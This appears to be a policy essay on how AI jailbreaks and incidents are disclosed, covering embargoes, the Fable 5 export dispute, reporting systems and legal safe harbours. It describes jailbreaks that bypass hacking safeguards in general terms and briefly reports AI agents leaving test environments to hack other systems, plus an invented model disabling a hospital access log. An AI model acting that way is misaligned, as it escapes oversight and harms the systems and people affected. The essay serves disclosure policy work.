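AI systems now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. In June, companies and researchers published about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

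An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that an AI model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. In the same discussion, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, said that separate groups using AI were reporting the same flaw during a single embargo. Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle pointed to other maintainers who seemed to agree with Stanley.

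If an attacker has a 1% chance each day of independently finding a particular flaw, the chance of finding it is about 60% over a 90-day embargo and about 13% over a 14-day one. If AI raises the daily chance to 5%, the chance over 14 days rises to about 50%. Shorter embargoes make sense in that case as long as the maintainers can write fixes that quickly, but many can't.

### When the flaw is in the model

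Embargoes work even less well for flaws in how an AI model behaves. A programmer can usually find and replace the faulty code behind a software flaw, but a jailbreak exploits what the model learned in training, and there may be nothing comparable to replace. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that models are probabilistic, so the same request may get past the safeguards on one attempt and fail on the next. Customers often can't see which version they are using, and a finder may be unable to reproduce the problem after the developer changes something.

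When a model runs on the developer's own computers, a new filter protects every customer at once, an advantage that makers of installed software lack. But the filter may miss variations of the same trick and may block harmless requests. With an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded a copy can leave the filter out, so an embargo that lasts until everyone has the fix might never end. A fixed deadline would work better. Once it passed, the finder could publish the general problem but withhold the exact prompts.

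The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If the person who finds it tells only one developer, the other companies' customers remain exposed, but telling every developer gives more people the chance to leak it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. They found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models might well have had the same weakness. The finder usually has to contact each company separately and fill in a different form for each.

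### What happened when Amazon told the White House

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also develops rival models, found a flaw, shared by other models, that let users get round some of these safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as ordinary disclosure would require. But on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they asked him to tell the treasury secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs these events from the accounts of people on several sides.

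The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the administration's differing account, saying that officials had warned Anthropic but its chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that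 Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials had shown no sign of concern before the warning.

Whoever is right about the warning, the government used the report to force a product off the market, and it acted against only one of the companies whose models could do the same thing. It did not leak the flaw or, as far as anyone knows, use it to hack anybody. But a developer that finds a weakness its model shares with others could reasonably conclude that the first company to tell the government will be the one that suffers. Rivals might also be tempted to report each other's flaws to officials before the developer has had time to respond.

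Governments can handle such findings more quietly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it with special access and found ways round its hacking safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI disclosed this when it launched the model. The institute had a working relationship with OpenAI and employed staff who could judge how serious the problem was. The American officials who acted on Amazon's report at first gave Anthropic only a spoken account of the evidence, according to Anthropic's statement of 12 June.

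### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, tries to replace the separate forms with one. The finder answers a few questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously. Only six fields are required. The finder can then download the report or send it to any combination of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally, so spies can't steal them all from one place, although every recipient still has a copy.

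FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA. Most were North American or European, so the design provides little evidence of how a researcher in Nairobi or Shanghai would choose which governments to trust. They also haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

A good reporting form is no use if the developer ignores the report or forbids the finder to tell anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe both problems in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give dangerous chemical weapons advice, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports on biological and chemical dangers, but finders must sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. It is unclear whether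 those agreements let a finder warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but may benefit if they commission more testing.

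One proposal is for developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements immediately. People who find flaws would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but they could describe the problem publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. They could tell governments and other affected developers before then. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive and grade reports, then notify every affected developer and the "relevant government entities" at the same time. It would also set a limited embargo, pay finders from a fund that developers support, and publish how long each developer took to fix its models.

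Telling all the developers at once is fairer than what happened to Anthropic, and it stops one company from learning about a rival's weakness first. But "relevant government entities" doesn't specify which governments. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, and its customers are all over the world. If the clearinghouse tells only the US government, other countries again have to wait for American officials to pass the warning on. If it tells every government, one of them may want to keep the jailbreak for its own use.

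The clearinghouse could avoid some of this by sending different versions to different readers, as with the Heron 3 report. Developers would get the method, because they can't block it otherwise. Governments would get the names of the affected models, the severity, anything users should switch off, and the date the embargo ends. A government institute that wanted to check a fix could ask for the method too, if it had agreed not to pass it to its country's spies. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether it kept that promise.

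## Does legal protection produce candour or hide failures?

Before an AI developer tells anyone about a failure, its lawyers ask who could later use the account against the company, and the safest advice is often to share nothing. Companies therefore say they would share far more if the law protected their reports. Critics reply that this protection also keeps the facts from victims, investors and the public, who may never learn that the company was negligent.

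Legal protection can both encourage candour and hide a failure in the same report. In the invented case of Heron 3, a model that switched off a hospital's access log for nine hours, a frank account would help other developers protect their customers' logs. It would also help a patient whose file somebody opened during that time to prove that the developer had been careless. Keeping the account out of court would make the developer more likely to write it, but it would also make the patient more likely to lose a case against the developer.

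### What the lawyers worry about

| Exposure | How a report creates it | Usual remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Rivals learn about each other's products and plans | An exemption for safety information, or official guidance | Deals on prices, output or launch dates |
| Private lawsuits | A customer or shareholder uses the report as evidence | Immunity for the act of sharing; a rule that keeps the report out of court | Claims over the failure itself, based on other evidence |
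| Public-records requests | A journalist or rival asks an agency for its copy | An exemption from records laws | Leaks, and records laws in other countries |
| Use by the regulator | An agency fines the company because of its own report | A ban on that use, or a recipient that cannot punish | Evidence the agency finds elsewhere |
| Export and privacy rules | The report carries controlled technology or personal data abroad | Licences, exemptions, approved contracts, deleting personal data | Delay, and rules that differ between countries |

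Antitrust law allows competitors to talk to each other but bans agreements that restrain trade, and a court may infer such an agreement if rivals have been exchanging prices or plans. In the United States, people who overpaid as a result can claim three times their loss. The two American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. An explanation of how Heron 3 found the password is close to that kind of information, but a message that the developer will delay the launch by two months is not, because a rival that knows about the delay can slow down too without losing ground.

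Lawsuits affect what companies write down as well as what they share. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, the security firm Mandiant wrote a report for the bank's lawyers. A judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, partly because the bank would have wanted one even without a lawsuit and had sent copies to about fifty employees and four regulators.

Incident reports sent abroad are subject to privacy and export law. European law can treat IP addresses, which are common in server logs, as personal data. To send its logs to an American partner, a company in Paris needs a legal basis, such as a standard contract or the partner's certification under the EU–US data agreement. The Wassenaar exemption from export controls may not cover sharing with a rival that only wants to learn from an incident, because the rival isn't responsible for handling it.

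### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with most of these exposures together. (As Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out, it is separate from the 2018 law that created CISA, the agency with the same initials.) It covers the indicators that members of Automated Indicator Sharing exchange, and measures to defend against attacks. Its main protections are:

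- Nobody can sue a company for sharing this information, as long as the company follows the Act's procedures.
- Competitors may exchange it for security purposes without breaking antitrust law. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts are still illegal.
- Information sent to the federal government is exempt from public-records requests.
- Sending it does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
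- Agencies may not use it to take enforcement action against lawful activities, though it can inform new rules on computer security.

The legal blog Inside Privacy and the law firm Hunton describe most of these protections, and Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) confirms that they cover antitrust. In return, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. It generally has to use the channel CISA runs to be protected from lawsuits when it sends information to the government.

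The Act protects the message but not the events the message describes. If OpenAI had used the Act to warn other developers in July 2026, nobody could have sued over the warning, but a Hugging Face customer could still have sued over stolen data.

The statute covers some AI incidents but not others. Hugging Face's mystery server name would count as an indicator, and a list of commands that agents used to break in probably would too. A hospital's report that a chatbot invented a drug dose would not, because nobody's computer security was at risk. The statute does not specifically address AI, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that he could argue the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add others, for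 example on distillation attacks.

The protection is also weak across borders. The Act's definitions leave foreign governments out of the list of recipients, so an American developer can claim protection in an American court for warning a British company but not for warning the Australian government. American statutes also do not bind Australian courts.

Companies have twice lost even this limited protection. The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not restore it until 12 November, in the bill that ended a government shutdown. It expired again on 30 January 2026. President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that applied retroactively from the first lapse, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that kept sharing during the lapses were therefore protected in the end, but they could not have counted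 on that at the time.

That renewal ran to 30 September. A short-term funding package then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of the first week of December, the Act is still in force but has only days left. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Starks reports that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November to adopt the House's extension, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws at machine speed.

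Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to the Act itself. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, will support a long renewal only if it includes a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office also want a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress has been renewing the Act for only months at a time, which makes it hard for companies to plan a sharing programme that would run for years.

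### ANCHOR-CI and the limits of a closed door

Companies that meet officials as a group face a different problem, because American law generally requires a committee that advises a federal agency to meet in public and release its papers. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) exempted a new body from this law so that companies running power plants, banks and other infrastructure could discuss their weaknesses in private. DHS's official notice, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), cited years of complaints from industry, whose chief worry was the disclosure of proprietary data. The department also promised some openness, including a public membership list and agendas, and notice of scheduled meetings.

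In March 2025, DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended both the council, known as CIPAC, and the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. On 1 July 2026 DHS published a notice establishing a successor to CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Its councils will advise DHS through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). The notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, again exempts the meetings from the open-committee law because of the "sensitive nature of the subject matter".

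ANCHOR-CI depends on the same power of the secretary of homeland security as CIPAC did. One secretary created CIPAC's exemption and another ended it nineteen years later, without a vote in Congress. CyberScoop reported that infrastructure companies felt blindsided. An AI developer invited to a new council would have to consider that the council might close just as suddenly, leaving the developer's documents in government files.

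CIPAC's records were never as safe as some members seem to have thought. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections were critical to open dialogue, according to CyberScoop. But CISA's official explanation of CIPAC's exemption (2024) mentions no immunity from lawsuits or antitrust claims, and says the records were subject to public-records requests unless an ordinary exemption applied, such as the one for trade secrets. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official calls the belief that the records were exempt a common misconception.

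A meeting held only to brief officials did not need CIPAC, because a briefing is not group advice. A developer could therefore have told officials about an escaped agent without CIPAC. It would have needed CIPAC's exemption if officials and several companies had met regularly to agree on recommendations. Even then, its slides would have needed protection under another law.

ANCHOR-CI may also be less open than CIPAC was. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that the new notice omits many details in CIPAC's charter, including rules on ethics, meetings, membership lists and record-keeping. Bylaws may add these later, but until then outsiders can't be sure of finding out who attends. CISA's director now approves members and can remove them, whereas industry councils under CIPAC mostly governed themselves. A company that fears losing its seat may avoid telling officials that their own mistakes made an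 incident worse.

### Three disputes in the autumn of 2026

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

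The subscribers have to show that the companies had an agreement, and similar public statements are not usually enough. Their complaint is also about slower development, not incident reports. But if the case goes forward, their lawyers will want to see what the companies told each other in private, and messages in an incident-sharing group would be an obvious place to look. Even a weak lawsuit could make engineers more careful about what they send.

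In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position is reasonable, since companies could use a loosely written exemption to agree on when to release models. Guidance is safer for customers, though it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. An existing American law offers something in between. Companies that notify the authorities of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages, and a court must weigh the venture's benefits to competition. An incident-sharing group might qualify, because the law covers the exchange and analysis of research information.

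The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after they disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The reported plan does not name Google or Meta, which have also acknowledged break-ins. Their cases may be less serious, but other companies could conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic face investigation because they explained the most.

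The Commission can hardly ignore a break-in because the company responsible reported it, but it could publish a policy on how much credit it gives for prompt disclosure. The AI Act requires national authorities to consider whether a company reported its own violation when they set most fines. The separate article on fines for general-purpose models requires proportionate fines but does not list self-reporting as a factor. A published policy would fill this gap without giving anyone immunity.

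The third dispute concerns employees. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group that had studied the Hugging Face agents. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

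These accounts don't show what information the researchers shared or whether they had permission, but the dispute does show that protecting a company may do little for its staff. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees when they report a serious danger, provided they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. The law does not list outside evaluators among those recipients. If a sharing arrangement depends on engineers talking frankly to outsiders, their employer should agree in advance on who may talk to whom, and about what.

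### When customers and governments punish the messenger

Immunity from lawsuits would not have spared South Africa the travel bans that followed its report of the Omicron variant. The government told the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021, and by the next evening Britain had announced a ban on flights from six countries. The United States, the European Union and others soon followed.

South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at finding variants. It had a point, because Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the travel bans began. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the South African work, warned that cancelled flights could also cut off the chemicals his laboratories needed to track the virus. International health rules require governments not to restrict travel more than necessary,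 but nobody can force them to comply. The United States lifted its ban after about a month.

South African scientists kept sharing their findings after the travel bans, and helped to identify two more Omicron subvariants in 2022. That is encouraging, but companies have less incentive to report flaws in their models, because scientists gain recognition for publishing such discoveries, while a company that reports a flaw mostly worries its customers. The American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June partly resembled the travel bans, in that officials restricted the one model they had heard about while others with the same weakness stayed on sale.

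To protect companies from this, governments would have to limit their reactions. They could promise to check whether other models share a flaw before restricting one, and to review any restriction within a week. Large customers could promise not to cancel a contract solely because a company promptly reported an incident. South Africa would probably have benefited more from a similar promise about flight restrictions than from any confidentiality rule.

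### Does protection raise reporting?

Health care has the longest record, but the evidence rarely isolates the effect of legal protection. In 2004 Denmark required hospital staff to report events that harmed or could have harmed patients, and banned their employers and the authorities from punishing them because of a report. Reports grew from several thousand in the first year to well over 100,000 a year a decade later. Some of the growth came from extending the scheme to family doctors and nursing homes, and the duty to report may have mattered as much as the protection. Danish patients can also claim compensation without proving that anyone was negligent, so they lose less when a report stays confidential.

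American hospitals show that fear of punishment is only part of the problem. The US health department's inspector general, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients in October 2008. In 62% of all the events, staff saw nothing to report. Legal protection cannot help when staff don't recognise that something should be reported. OpenAI's staff had much the same difficulty with the messages their agents left in May.

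Openness with victims does not always bring more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when the care had been poor. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that candour without legal immunity is ruinous.

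In cybersecurity, the evidence that liability protection increases voluntary sharing is weak. Automated Indicator Sharing offered the 2015 Act's full protection, yet in its early years only a handful of members contributed anything. After the Act first lapsed, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that the lapse had "quietly reshaped" how organisations should approach sharing. But a year later Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though he thought uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. His members already shared regularly, so they were the least likely to stop.

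There is better evidence that legal risk damages the record of what went wrong. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. They found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all, in case a court later orders its release. This can make it hard for a company to learn from its own breach, and harder still to help a rival learn from it.

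Secrecy also harms victims. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they began requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen, and estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. The reduction is modest, but it comes from letting people protect themselves, so a legal shield that delayed notices to victims would lose some of that benefit.

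Protection therefore seems more likely to improve the reports companies write than to persuade reluctant companies to send them. This is a good reason to protect a detailed analysis of causes, but not the fact that an incident happened.

### Designing a safe harbour

A law can keep an incident report out of court while leaving other evidence of what the company did available. Congress took this approach in a 2022 law on reporting serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Nobody can use a report made under that law, or drafts written only to prepare it, as evidence in court. Lawyers can still obtain logs, emails and other records that the company would have had without the report. Under a similar rule for AI, the patient in the Heron 3 case could not see the developer's confidential analysis, but could demand the log settings and question the engineers.

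Companies may try to extend legal protection to ordinary records by storing them with protected ones. A Florida hospital argued that accounts of its mistakes were confidential because it kept them in its patient-safety system. In 2017 the state's supreme court ordered their release, because Florida law required the hospital to keep those records anyway.

It is harder to decide whether investigators may follow leads from a protected report. Suppose a regulator reads that Heron 3 used an account called "db-admin2" and then demands that account's records. If the law forbids this, a company could keep investigators from using much of the evidence by reporting everything it knew. A similar protection helped Oliver North, an American official in the Iran–Contra affair, who testified to Congress with immunity. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced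 witnesses at the trial. For AI incidents, it would be better to keep the report itself out of court and let investigators follow its leads.

Time limits encourage companies to report quickly, and American pilots get limited immunity only if they file within ten days. But a company that misses a strict deadline has no further reason to report, so the protection could shrink in steps. A report within three days of discovery might rule out any fine for honest mistakes, and one within thirty days might halve it. The law would have to define discovery carefully, since OpenAI's lawyers, for example, would prefer to date it from 20 July rather than from the first signs in May.

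Confidentiality can also expire. An agency could publish the main facts once a fix is available, and the full report after two years, except for any passage the company shows is still dangerous. This would give critics much of what they want, and the developer's launch plans would be out of date by then. Investors in public companies need to know sooner. American securities rules generally require those companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and no safe harbour for AI reports should override that.

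Finally, a company should lose its protection if it hides an incident or files a false report. The 2022 law does some of this. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators and prosecutors, who may use it. The authorities can treat concealment and disclosure very differently, as they did at Uber. In 2016 its security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay $100,000 to hackers who had taken data on 57 million people, and hid the theft from a federal agency that was already investigating the company. New managers disclosed it a year later. Prosecutors cited the managers' openness when they agreed not to charge Uber, but a jury convicted Sullivan in 2022.

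Proving concealment requires records, so GovAI's proposal to specify which records developers must keep should accompany its proposed pilot of safe harbours. The pilot should also compare companies that receive protection with similar companies that do not, or at least count reports before and after protection begins, because hardly any existing schemes have done either.

A safe harbour in one country will not reassure a company whose report will be shared with another. If California promised not to use a report against a developer and then sent it to the European Commission, the Commission could still open a case. The sending government would have to get the same promise from each recipient first, or share only the information others need to protect themselves.
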